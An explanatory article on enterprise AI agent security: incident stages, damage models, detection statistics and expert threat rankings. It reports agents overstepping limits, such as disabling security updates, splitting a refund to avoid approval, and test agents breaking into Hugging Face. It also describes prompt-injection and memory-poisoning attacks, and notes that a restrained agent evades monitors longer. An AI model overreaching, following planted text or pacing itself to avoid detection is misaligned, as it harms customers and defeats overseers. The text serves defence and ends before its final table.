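# AI agents in the enterprise in 2026: security threats and how far a misbehaving agent gets before detection

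## AI agents in companies and the stages of a security incident

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained to produce text) that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools, often without a person approving each step. Its output may be a database query, a payment or a deleted file, so it can have effects without anyone acting on it, unlike a chatbot's answer. Companies use agents to answer support tickets, process invoices and install software patches. An agent needs a delegated credential to do this work, which is a key, token or login that lets it act with a person's or a service's access rights. An agent's reach is everything its credentials and connections let it read, change or destroy. Security staff call the extent of the damage this makes possible the blast radius.

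Agents sometimes take actions their operator did not authorise. The harm depends on what the agent can access and how long it continues before somebody notices and stops it. The chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for a company's security, has to manage both. One CISO at a healthcare company, speaking of compromised systems in general, told the consultancy Deloitte that trying to prevent every compromise would make it very hard to do business. On this view, the aim is to detect a compromise quickly and contain it before its impact grows.

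Official definitions of an agent agree on the main parts. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute, describes an agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", ordinary software that gives the model tools. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, adds memory, outside data sources and planning workflows, and notes that some agents create sub-agents for parts of a task. Commenters who replied to NIST widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that the old principles of security still apply but need adapting, according to *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026).

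### One refund, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a customer tells an online retailer that a £40 kettle arrived broken, and the retailer's AI support agent handles the ticket. In the design assumed here, the model only writes text, such as a request to look up an order. The scaffolding, which is the software around the model, reads that text, attaches a credential and sends the request to the order system.

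| Step | What happens | Credential | Record left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ticket's arrival triggers the agent, which reads it | Helpdesk token | Helpdesk log: time, ticket number, agent's account |
| 2 | The scaffolding sends the ticket and the retailer's instructions to the model | Key for the model provider | Prompt and reply, if the retailer stores them |
| 3 | The model requests the order, and the scaffolding queries the customer database | Database account with read access | Query log: account, table, time |
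| 4 | The model requests a £40 refund, and the scaffolding passes it to the payment provider | Payment key with refund rights | Ledger line: amount, order, key |
| 5 | The agent writes to the customer and closes the ticket | Helpdesk token | The message and the ticket's new status |

The ledger shows that a key with refund rights issued a refund, but not why. Any record of the reason would be in the prompt log from step 2, which belongs to a different system and which the retailer may not keep. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that long reasoning chains make these logs very large, and that they are often repetitive and loosely structured, so it is hard to extract anything meaningful from them.

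The records also depend on whose credential the agent uses. If a developer set the agent up with an employee's login, every system will record that the employee looked up the order and paid the refund. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) treats this as impersonation and proposes "on-behalf-of" tokens that identify both the user who delegated the authority and the agent acting on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a more detailed token that names the person, the task, the permitted tools and kinds of action, the places data may go, a budget and an expiry time. It also recommends that an agent pass on only a subset of its own permissions to another agent.

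For the kettle, the agent might get a token that allows one refund of up to £50 on one order and expires after ten minutes. This is least privilege, the practice of giving an agent only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Many companies give agents broader access. TechTarget's *AI agents are running wild* says the most common point of failure is developers giving agents high-privilege keys to make integration easier, though this is a trade-press judgement without a count behind it. A narrow token would stop a £4,000 refund, but not a £40 refund to a customer whose kettle works.

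### Error, overreach and hijacking

A misbehaving agent is one that acts outside what its operator authorised, and it can get there in quite different ways.

The simplest case is an error. For example, two of the retailer's customers share a name, so the agent opens the wrong account and refunds an order that nobody complained about.

Overreach is different because the agent is doing its intended job but takes it too far. Suppose the retailer lets the agent refund up to £50 and requires a supervisor's approval for larger refunds, but also instructs it to close every ticket within the hour. The retailer owes a customer £120, no supervisor is online, and the agent issues three refunds of £40. Although the payment key allowed each refund, this is a scope violation, an action beyond the permissions or purpose that the operator intended. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of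 an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots. Researchers call such behaviour specification gaming, and it also happens in practice. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an agent that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list to get its user a place.

In hijacking, an outsider steers the agent. Somebody sends the retailer a ticket that begins with a complaint but later tells the agent to look up other customers and put their addresses in its reply, and the agent does so. This is prompt injection, where someone plants text in material an agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. The sender could not query the customer database but the agent could, a pattern security staff call the "confused deputy".

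An attacker may also hijack an agent through a connected tool. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component attached to a support-ticket agent. The agent still relies on permission checks it passed at start-up, and the attacker moves from it to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

Official categories differ slightly. NIST's request separates attacks on a model and deliberately planted backdoors from the risk that an uncompromised model does harm anyway, which includes both error and overreach. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, slides for a NIST workshop in May, proposed two classes, "AI under attack" and "AI-induced incidents", and planned separate guidance for each. This is sensible in principle, but a wrong refund leaves the same ledger line whatever caused it, and the first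 responder needs to know the cause to decide what to do next. An error will probably recur on every similar ticket. After an overreach, an agent blocked from one route may take another. After a hijacking, someone outside the company is likely to try again, perhaps on other agents that read the same text.

### From the first unauthorised action to recovery

The hijacked support agent can serve to lay out an incident in order. The times are invented.

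1. **First unauthorised action, 10:02.** The agent opens the record of a customer who has nothing to do with the ticket.
2. **First recorded trace, 10:02.** The database log gains a line with the account, the table and the time.
3. **Alert, 10:20.** A monitoring rule fires because the account has read far more records than usual, and a notice joins the security team's queue.
4. **Recognition, 11:45.** An analyst opens the notice, compares the queries with the ticket and finds nothing in the customer's complaint to explain them.
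5. **Decision to act, 12:00.** The analyst and the head of support agree to suspend the agent, although tickets will pile up.
6. **Containment, 12:25.** Staff revoke the last credential with which the agent could do harm.
7. **Recovery, the following days.** The retailer establishes what leaked, tells the affected customers and returns a repaired agent to service.

Detection latency is the time from an agent's first unauthorised action until a person or system able to respond recognises it as a problem, which is 103 minutes in this case. Containment time runs from that recognition until the agent can do no further harm. Here it is 40 minutes, including the 15 minutes people spent deciding. The exposure window is the sum of the two, 143 minutes. It excludes recovery because the damage has stopped growing by then.

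The retailer could have reported a detection time of 18 minutes by counting only to the alert, but nobody who could stop the agent knew anything was wrong for another 85 minutes. A published "time to detect" therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these stages it counts to.

Standard incident response practice makes the same distinction. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's general guide, defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login or a transaction request. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence. For response purposes, an incident exists once someone has analysed the adverse events, allowed for known false positives and declared that they meet the organisation's criteria. The guide lists alerting staff and declaring an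 incident as separate outcomes. It also states that potentially adverse events are generally so numerous that software must filter them before people look. A log entry is one event among many, and an unread alert marks a possible adverse event that nobody has checked yet.

The "something able to respond" can be a machine. If the rule that fired at 10:20 had also suspended the agent, recognition and alert would have coincided and containment might have taken seconds, but every false alarm would have halted customer support. Inline prevention, a check that can block an agent's action before it takes effect, is better still. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists live monitoring, alerts, logging and a means of halting an agent as separate items in the advice it published in July, and a company can easily have logs but no way to halt an agent.

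Real incidents can skip stages. A customer may complain before any alert fires, and Nelson and colleagues recommend a channel for such outside reports. The trace may also be missing altogether. In one of the Australian guidance's scenarios, a malicious insider asks a patching agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. A shadow agent, one used at a company without the security team's knowledge or approval, may leave records, but nobody is looking at them.

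Containment is also hard to date to a single moment. Nelson and colleagues describe a trade-off between restoring normal operations quickly and watching the attacker longer to learn more, and they warn that a superficial search for affected systems can let an incident continue unseen elsewhere. Agents make that search harder. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a single agent identity can run as hundreds of simultaneous instances that all present the same credential. Stopping one instance leaves the rest running, while revoking the credential stops all of them, including those working properly. It also stops any other software that uses the same credential, which gives people a reason to hesitate. Tokens that expire within minutes ease this problem if someone also stops the agent from getting new ones.

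It was still unclear in 2026 how much of the ordinary incident playbook applied to agents. According to an abstract for the same May workshop at NIST (2026), every phase of the traditional response cycle needs rethinking when the asset under attack is a model or an autonomous agent.

### Why valid credentials make misbehaviour hard to see

Much security monitoring looks for stolen passwords, logins from odd places and known malicious programs. The hijacked support agent showed none of these signs. Its queries came from the right server and account, through a tool it had permission to use. Access systems commonly check an identity once and then trust the whole session. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, considers this unsound for agents because their behaviour and security context change so quickly. *AI Identity* argues that a valid credential is necessary but cannot prove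 that the agent is carrying out the intent of the person or company it acts for.

Monitoring that learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it works tolerably for a service account but less well for an agent. A service account is the kind of login that a nightly billing program uses, and that program reads the same tables in the same order every night. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that an agent chooses its actions at runtime from inputs its developer never saw. Even identical prompts can lead to different actions. An agent's normal activity therefore varies widely, and much misbehaviour falls within that range. The Australian guidance describes a hypothetical attacker who compromises a purchasing agent, then alters contracts and approves payments under the agent's trusted identity, while the audit logs "appear legitimate and delay detection".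 The scenario gives no figure for the delay.

Computer Weekly's *Why AI agents are one prompt away from ransomware* reports an example that Leigh McMullen, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, gave at a security conference in Sydney. Somebody asks an agent to find the files in a corporate directory that nobody has touched for six months, upload them to the cloud and encrypt the local copies. This is a sensible way to tidy storage, but ransomware, a type of malicious software, also copies and encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment from the victim. "You're not going to be able to tell them apart behaviourally," McMullen said.

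Google Cloud describes a ransomware detector for its file-storage service that recognises attempts to encrypt or corrupt files en masse and then stops the files from syncing. McMullen's archiving job could well trigger it. If staff exempt the agent so that the job can finish, the exemption will still apply if the agent is hijacked. The security vendor Sophos, writing about attackers who encrypt a server's files from another machine, says that the encryption reaches the server as ordinary file writes from a trusted session, and that any signal comes only after thousands of files are gone. Sophos sells protection against such attacks, but an agent encrypting files remotely would produce much the same activity on the server.

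McMullen's claim should be limited to behaviour, though. The two cases differ in who holds the decryption key, who controls the cloud account and whether anyone at the company asked for the job, and none of this is visible in the file activity. To use this information, a monitor has to join records from separate systems, connecting the file server's log with the instruction that started the agent. The Australian guidance similarly recommends flagging discrepancies between an agent's stated intentions and its observed behaviour, and checking the agent's own reports against independent system logs.

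McMullen also warned that an agent that keeps such permissions indefinitely is "one prompt away" from a threat actor convincing it to do something evil. If the permission to encrypt had lapsed when the archiving job ended, a later malicious request would fail at the file server. The failure would also appear in the log, where an analyst could interpret it far more easily than a successful attempt to encrypt a directory.

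## How damage grows while an agent goes undetected

Some kinds of misbehaviour do more damage the longer an agent runs, but others do not. A simple model shows how they differ. The model is illustrative and not based on incident data, and its inputs are assumptions unless a source is named.

Let $r$ be the number of harmful actions per hour, $h$ the harm each one does (in pounds or leaked records, for example), $T$ the exposure window in hours, and $C$ the ceiling, which is the most harm the agent's reach allows. Harm means what remains after recovery, so if a deleted file has a good backup, the only harm is the effort of restoring it. The damage $D$ depends on how the harm occurs over time.

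### Three shapes of damage

**One irreversible action.** An agent sends the whole customer list to a stranger, or wipes a database that has no backup.

$$D(T) = C \quad \text{for every } T > 0$$

All the damage happens at the start, so a company that notices within a minute loses the same data as one that notices after a month. Faster detection helps the company warn its customers sooner, but only giving the agent less access or checking the action before it took effect would have saved any of the data.

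**Steady accumulation.** An agent pays wrong refunds or reads records it should not, one after another, at a roughly constant pace.

$$D(T) = \min(r h T,\; C)$$

Each hour an agent goes undetected adds the same amount of damage until $T^* = C/(rh)$, when the agent has done all the damage its access allows. After that, further delay in detecting it adds no damage.

**Compounding.** Each gain opens further access. An agent finds a login in one system, uses it to enter another, and finds more logins there. If the hourly harm grows at a continuous rate $g$, then

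$$D(T) = \min\left(\frac{r h}{g}\left(e^{gT} - 1\right),\; C\right)$$

The rate of harm doubles every $\ln 2 / g$ hours, so the agent does the most harm in the last hour before containment, provided it has not yet reached the ceiling.

Many actions can be undone only for a while. A retailer can cancel a payment until the bank sends its batch, or restore a file until a newer backup overwrites the old one. If an action can be undone for $U$ hours, the damage is close to zero when the exposure window $T$ is shorter than $U$, and complete when it is longer. Cutting the exposure window from 20 hours to 10 therefore prevents nearly all the damage if the bank sends the batch after 12 hours, but none of it if the batch goes after four.

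### A worked example at 163 actions an hour

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, according to the company's timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. That is an average of 163 actions an hour over 107.8 hours. At this pace, agents that go undetected for a five-hour afternoon could take about 800 actions, and agents that go undetected from six in the evening until nine the next morning could take about 2,450.

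The pace varied a lot from day to day. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) lists 1,135 actions for 10 July and 7,677 for 11 July. Five hours would allow about 240 actions at the slower day's pace and about 1,600 at the faster day's.

If the retailer's hijacked support agent takes 163 actions an hour, and one in ten opens a customer record it has no reason to read, it leaks about 16 records an hour. The table compares this steady leak with a single export of everything the agent can reach, and with a leak that starts at the same rate but doubles every two hours as the agent finds new logins.

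| Shape | Records within reach | Lost after 1 hour | Lost after 5 hours | Lost after 15 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One export | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Steady leak | 1,000 | 16 | 82 | 245 |
| Compounding leak | 1,000 | 19 | 219 | 1,000 |
| One export | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Steady leak | 50 | 16 | 50 | 50 |
| Compounding leak | 50 | 19 | 50 | 50 |

With 1,000 records in reach, cutting the detection window from 15 hours to five prevents two thirds of the loss from a steady leak and more than three quarters of the loss from a compounding one. Cutting it only to ten hours prevents none of the compounding loss, because that agent leaks all 1,000 records in about nine hours. With 50 records in reach, even a five-hour window prevents no loss. The steady leak reaches all 50 in about three hours.

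Limiting how many records an agent can reach may also fail to reduce the damage. If the agent leaks records steadily and the retailer stops it after 15 hours, it will have leaked only 245, so cutting its reach from 1,000 records to 300 makes no difference.

The table also treats every harmful action as equally bad, which poorly describes the Hugging Face intrusion. A count of actions measures effort, and one action could do more harm than 17,600 others. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "most actions went nowhere." *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) reports that the company's controls refused 84 operations against its credential and key stores, but that a single secret the agents did open held 136 keys. By Dubach's dates, the roughly 4,900 actions of the first two days came before the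 agents had entered Hugging Face's production systems.

For an agent like this, a more useful measure is the chance that it has already found something valuable. Suppose each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success after $n$ actions is then $1 - 0.999^n$, which is 56% after five hours and 91% after 15. To keep that chance at 10%, someone would have to stop the agent within about 40 minutes. An agent that learns from its failures would probably do better than these figures, because its later attempts would be more likely to succeed.

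Access compounded at Hugging Face, but in a jump rather than along the formula's smooth curve. By noze's account, the agents had full control of one machine by 19:53 on 11 July, and at 22:43 a single stolen credential gave them administrator rights over several internal clusters, which are groups of machines that run software together. Defenders had less than three hours to prevent that second step. Wider access increases the damage agents can do, but the confirmed harm was far smaller than this access allowed. Dubach notes that Hugging Face found no bulk extraction from its database and no unauthorised software change that shipped.

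### Rare misbehaviour and false alarms

To catch misbehaving agents sooner, a company could set its monitors to raise an alarm at the slightest oddity. This would produce more false alarms than most people expect, because misbehaviour is rare.

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them bad. A detector that catches 99% of bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones would raise about ten true alarms and 10,000 false ones a day, so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. At five minutes per alarm, analysts would need more than 830 hours to review a single day's alarms. If every alarm automatically suspended an agent, the company would have about 10,000 needless interruptions a day.

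The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rarely there is anything to detect. In 2000, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied the idea to computer security. Its example is a hypothetical small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. For about two thirds of the alarms to be genuine, the detector had to catch every intrusion and wrongly flag no more than one harmless record in 100,000. The false alarm rate mattered much more than the detection rate. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduced the share of genuine alarms only from 66% to 58%.

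Axelsson made clear that his frequencies were assumptions. He knew of no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he relied on studies of people who supervise power stations, paper mills and other plants. These suggested that most operators would lose all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false, if not long before.

Loose alert settings, meant to shorten the exposure window, can therefore lengthen it. The retailer's alert waited 85 minutes in a queue. A more sensitive rule might have raised the alert sooner but placed it in a queue ten times as long. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same problem: acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless. It proposes a policy based on waiting times.

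Axelsson's arithmetic is limited because it treats each event separately. A misbehaving agent usually takes many actions, and a monitor can combine weak evidence from all of them.

### How many actions a detector needs to see

Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. A stream of observations follows one pattern, then switches to another at an unknown moment, and the monitor has to raise an alarm soon after the switch but seldom before it. E. S. Page published the standard method, CUSUM (cumulative sum), in 1954. In 1971, Gary Lorden developed the first theory of the shortest possible worst-case delay and showed that Page's method approaches it when false alarms are rare, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work.

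The method keeps a running score for each agent. After every action $x_n$, the monitor compares how probable that action is for a misbehaving agent, $p_1(x_n)$, with how probable it is for a well-behaved one, $p_0(x_n)$, and updates the score:

$$S_n = \max\left(0,\; S_{n-1} + \ln\frac{p_1(x_n)}{p_0(x_n)}\right)$$

Suspicious actions raise the score and ordinary ones lower it, but never below zero, so a long record of good behaviour can't offset later suspicious actions. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold. If the company wants an average of at least $\gamma$ actions between false alarms, a threshold of $\ln \gamma$ is enough, as *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) explains.

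The score is in nats, a unit of evidence based on natural logarithms. One nat multiplies the odds that an agent is misbehaving by about 2.72. An action that is twice as common among misbehaving agents as among well-behaved ones adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. A monitor that starts from odds of one in 100,000 needs 11.5 nats to reach even odds.

If each action of a misbehaving agent supplies $I$ nats on average, the shortest achievable delay is roughly

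$$\text{delay in actions} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{I}$$

*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives this as a lower bound that holds for large $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 100,000, a company with a million agent actions a day gets about ten false alarms daily. At 0.05 nats per action, the minimum delay is then about 230 actions, or 1.4 hours at 163 actions an hour. At 0.005 nats, it is about 2,300 actions, or 14 hours.

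Both values of $I$ are assumptions, but a simple example can illustrate them. Suppose a well-behaved support agent opens a customer record in 10% of its actions. If a hijacked agent does so in 20%, each action carries about 0.044 nats on average. If the hijacked agent limits itself to 13%, the average is about 0.0046 nats.

With these values, the more restrained agent does more damage before detection. The greedier agent reads about 26 excess records before it triggers the alarm, in roughly an hour and a half. The restrained agent takes 15 hours to trigger the alarm and reads about 75. It does a third as much harm per hour, but each of its actions leaves only a tenth as much evidence.

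By the same formula, tolerating more false alarms speeds up detection only slightly. At 0.05 nats of information per action, accepting 100 false alarms a day instead of ten shortens the delay from about 230 actions to 184, which saves 17 minutes. Ten times as much information per action would cut the delay to 23 actions. A company therefore usually gains more from a more informative signal, such as a comparison between the agent's queries and the ticket that prompted them. SANS, a security training organisation, recommends planting fake credentials as another such signal, because an agent cannot easily tell them from real ones and any use of them is a high-confidence sign of trouble.

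Even the poor detector from the million-action example becomes useful if each agent's flags are added together. Each flag adds $\ln(0.99/0.01)$, or 4.6 nats, of evidence, so three in a row exceed the threshold of 11.5. One agent taking ten bad actions in a row would very likely set off the alarm within a few steps, but ten agents taking one each probably would not. This assumes that false flags are independent, which is doubtful. An unusual but legitimate job, like archiving and encrypting old files, could trigger the same false flag hundreds of times in a row.

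The formula assumes independent observations, but *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the bound still holds for dependent ones if the average evidence per observation settles to a constant, though the value of $I$ changes. A more serious problem is that the method requires known patterns for both normal behaviour and misbehaviour. Nobody has a reliable pattern for misbehaviour that has not happened yet, and an agent's normal activity changes with each task. Some detectors are designed for a range of possible patterns, but according to *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009), they can be expected to perform worse than one designed for the correct pattern. The formula also assumes that misbehaviour starts abruptly and continues. The delay it gives covers only the time until the alarm, so recognising and containing the misbehaviour takes additional time.

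Real detectors are also slower than the theoretical minimum. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) tested monitors that look for the point where a language model starts making things up. With one false alarm per 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases they caught, but they caught fewer than a third. Including the misses raised the delay to between 56 and 66 tokens. Itkin attributed much of the gap to the learned score, which captured less than a quarter of the information available in the data. Monitoring text differs from monitoring an agent's actions, so these ratios may not carry over. If an agent monitor captured the same fraction, the 1.4 hours above would become more than six.

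Itkin also warns that a false alarm rate per token is far more lenient than the same rate per document, because a long document offers many chances for a false alarm. If errors are independent, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of an agent's actions would raise at least one false alarm in about 70% of innocent tasks that run to 120 actions. A vendor that quotes "1% false positives" therefore needs to state the unit, such as per action or per task.

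### When detection latency decides the damage

Detection latency determines the damage for an important class of agents, though not for all. These are agents whose damage is still growing when the company could realistically step in. For example, a support agent that can look up any of a million customers, one at a time, would need about seven years to leak all their records at 16 an hour. The number of customers it can reach therefore doesn't limit the damage in practice, and each hour of delay exposes another 16 customers.

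Even there, cutting an hour between recognition and containment prevents as much damage as cutting an hour before recognition. At this pace, the agent in the retailer's 143-minute incident would have leaked about 39 records, or about five if the 10:20 alert had automatically suspended the agent.

When an agent can use the access it has to gain more, how quickly defenders detect and stop it can matter more than anything else, but only if they act before it gains the access that lets it do the most damage. Cutting that time from three days to one helps little if the agent can become an administrator in three hours. In that case, removing the over-privileged credential would help more than any plausible improvement in monitoring.

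If an agent can get through all the data it has access to before anyone could respond, as with the 50 records in the table, the damage depends on how much it can access. When a single action causes the harm, the damage depends on whether that action can be undone. Companies can sometimes change how quickly damage grows. For example, if the retailer replaces a tool that exports the whole customer table with one that returns a single record per request, the agent leaks records steadily instead of all at once, and detecting it partway through can protect the rest.

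Faster analysts cannot lower the statistical floor. If each action gives the monitor 0.05 nats of evidence and one action in ten is a harmful read, the agent leaks about 23 records before even an ideal monitor of this kind raises an alert. A retailer that cannot accept losing 23 records has to get a stronger signal, block the reads before they happen, or give the agent access to fewer records.

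## Which threats experts and security chiefs rank first

Limiting an agent's reach and detecting misbehaviour sooner both cost money, so companies must choose which threats to prepare for first. Expert groups and security chiefs name much the same threats but rank them differently. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes top-ten lists of software risks, starts with attackers who steer an agent through planted text. In surveys, security staff more often start with agents with too much access, or with colleagues who paste company data into AI tools.

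### How OWASP and others drew up their lists

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025.

| Place | OWASP's entry | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent goal hijack | Planted text changes what the agent is trying to do |
| 2 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way |
| 3 | Identity and privilege abuse | The agent inherits or passes on access it should not have |
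| 4 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool, model or component is malicious |
| 5 | Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code |
| 6 | Memory and context poisoning | False or hostile text stays in the agent's stored notes and affects later tasks |
| 7 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges or alters messages between agents |
| 8 | Cascading failures | One error spreads through connected agents |
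| 9 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A convincing explanation leads a person to approve something harmful |
| 10 | Rogue agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose |

Hundreds of people contributed to the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, and a review board with members from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division gave feedback, according to Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025). OWASP also consulted banks, Airbus and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026). The launch post names a known exploit or incident for six of the ten entries but gives no formula for their order.

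OWASP did use a formula to rank the risks in its separate list for applications built on language models, updated in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) explains that a vote of practitioners counted for 75% of the ranking and data from 6,639 recorded incidents for 25%. Prompt injection came first and disclosure of sensitive information second. Excessive agency, which means giving a system too much power to act on its own, rose to third because both the vote and the incident data supported a higher rank.

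Several scenarios described earlier from the joint guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies depend on what an agent can access, such as the one in which a patching agent could clear firewall logs. The scenario in which an agent disables security updates requires no attacker.

More than 40 security executives and a Stanford research lab contributed to a briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium, which is behind a security standard for agents, according to Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*. The briefing groups the risks into three problems. The agent problem is that an agent with too much access can do damage through ordinary operation. The visibility problem is that companies do not know which AI tools their staff use or where the data goes. The trust problem is that a language model cannot reliably separate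 instructions from the material it is reading, which makes prompt injection possible. Some contributors work for companies that sell AI products, and at least some of the briefing's figures come from other people's surveys.

### What security chiefs put first

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, surveyed 100 CISOs at companies with more than 1,000 employees. The firm invests in security companies, so it benefits if CISOs buy new products. *The New Security Agenda* (Zhang and Colby, 2026) reports that the CISOs recalled their main priorities for 2026 as finding and managing vulnerabilities, and the software that collects and searches security logs. For 2027, the seven initiatives they chose most often all involved AI. Rodin's *Securing AI Agents Necessitates Autonomous Governance* reports that the share of CISOs who ranked the security of internal AI agents among their top five priorities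 rose by 28 percentage points, the largest increase on the list. Rodin is chief executive of Agen.co, a vendor with an interest in that result.

A rise of 28 points is probably too large to be chance, since the margin of error on such a change would be at most about 19 points if the 100 CISOs were a random sample. The bigger weakness is that the 2026 figure comes from memory. The CISOs gave both answers at the same time, after a summer in which agents had broken into Hugging Face, and those who now think agents were neglected may remember ranking them lower than they did.

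Zhang and Colby also asked about initiatives, and automating security operations, meaning using AI to handle alerts, received the most first-place votes. This doesn't rank threats, since a CISO can put automation first without thinking agents are dangerous. The survey's question about worries is closer to a threat ranking. Trent (2026), in a summary also titled *The New Security Agenda*, gives the top answers as employees leaking data into AI tools (47%) and agents exceeding their permissions or being compromised (46%), a difference of one person among the 100 respondents.

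Boston Consulting Group's March 2026 survey of 302 security leaders, published in *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026), seems to show different priorities. It found that 69% expected to spend more on cloud security and 65% on data security. Identity and access management, the category that would cover an agent's credentials, came ninth with 46%. In the same month, the research firm ETR (2026) announced that protection for generative AI had overtaken cloud security as the top budget priority among the 517 security-focused technology leaders it surveyed.

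Much of this disagreement may come from the questionnaires. BCG's list of product categories had no entry for AI or agent security, so respondents could not rank it first. BCG asked separately about AI controls, but only 70 people answered. Of those, 23%, or about 16 companies, were monitoring or logging their agents.

Practitioners rank prompt injection much lower than OWASP does. O'Reilly, a technical publisher, surveyed 209 security professionals in September, and only 11% counted it among their main concerns, according to Help Net Security's *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (2026). O'Reilly's Mike Loukides thought that figure was too low. Data leaking through commercial AI tools worried 49% of respondents. Asked about agents in particular, respondents were most concerned about excessive permissions or the lack of a clear owner, followed by poor monitoring.

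Zeltser's *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* describes a survey in which more than 300 professionals most often named agent identities and "runtime AI data" as worries. Runtime AI data means the prompts, retrieved documents and memory passing through an agent. An attacker would plant instructions in that data, so the wording of the survey options may matter here too. Some people who do not choose "prompt injection" from a list may still be worried about what their agents read.

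### How the leading threats work

Excessive permissions increase the damage that every other threat can do, though they do no harm by themselves. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, OWASP's definition of excessive agency covers more functionality, permissions or autonomy than necessary. The retailer's support agent has too much functionality if one of its tools can export the whole customer table, too many permissions if its payment key can refund any amount, and too much autonomy if nobody approves a large refund. Companies may not notice excess access, because an agent works just as well with it as without it. Cequence (2026), which sells protection for agents, reported that 94% of the security and IT leaders it surveyed were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, while 33% actually gave agents least-privilege access.

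Prompt injection lets an outsider use an agent's access. OWASP's example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's email and files. In the variant Sotiropoulos describes, an attacker sends the employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, it follows the instructions and sends earlier messages and attachments out of the company. The employee does not need to click anything. Copilot reads only what the employee is allowed to read, so an access check finds nothing wrong.

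No attacker is known to have used EchoLeak. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers in 2025 and said it had affected no customers. Sotiropoulos and colleagues nevertheless include it among risks they call "the lived experience" of early adopters. EchoLeak is good evidence that such an attack could work against a widely used product, but it doesn't show how often attackers try.

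Planted text can also take effect after a delay. If an agent keeps notes between tasks, an attacker may plant a false instruction in them, and the agent may follow it weeks later. An analyst who examines only the task that went wrong will find nothing suspicious.

Agents create new places for credentials to leak, including their prompts, their memory and the replies they get from tools. In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, a coding assistant holds a powerful token for GitHub, a site where companies store code, and leaks it to a less privileged agent when handing over a task. An attacker then asks the second agent to publish or delete a private repository, without needing to see the token. Cequence found that companies had paused or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, often without removing the credentials.

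A compromised tool or package reaches an agent through a supplier. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and may load a tool while running. A malicious tool can run harmful code, as any bad software package can. It can also return text that suggests a next step, which the agent may follow using its own credentials. One altered component can affect every company that uses it. Many companies keep a list of approved connections to guard against this, but Cequence found that only 49% of companies with such a list had a dedicated team regularly maintaining and auditing it.

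Shadow agents usually appear when an employee connects an agent to a work account to get something done. The agent gets the employee's access without anyone reviewing it. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, reported that 82% of enterprises had agents they did not know about. If a shadow agent misbehaves, nobody knows which credential to revoke, or even that there is an agent to stop.

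An AI agent can overreach without an attacker or a stolen key. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI that escapes and gathers resources with one that a company deploys legitimately and that then goes beyond its intended limits. It treats the second as the nearer-term priority because current systems are already capable of it. It also describes how, as an agent proves useful, staff check its work less critically, lose track of what it has done and gradually give it decisions they never meant to hand over. OWASP places the closest entry on its list, rogue agents, last.

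### What a company could expect to see

The table below is a judgement based on the mechanisms above, not on surveys or incident counts. Real cases will often fit more than one row.

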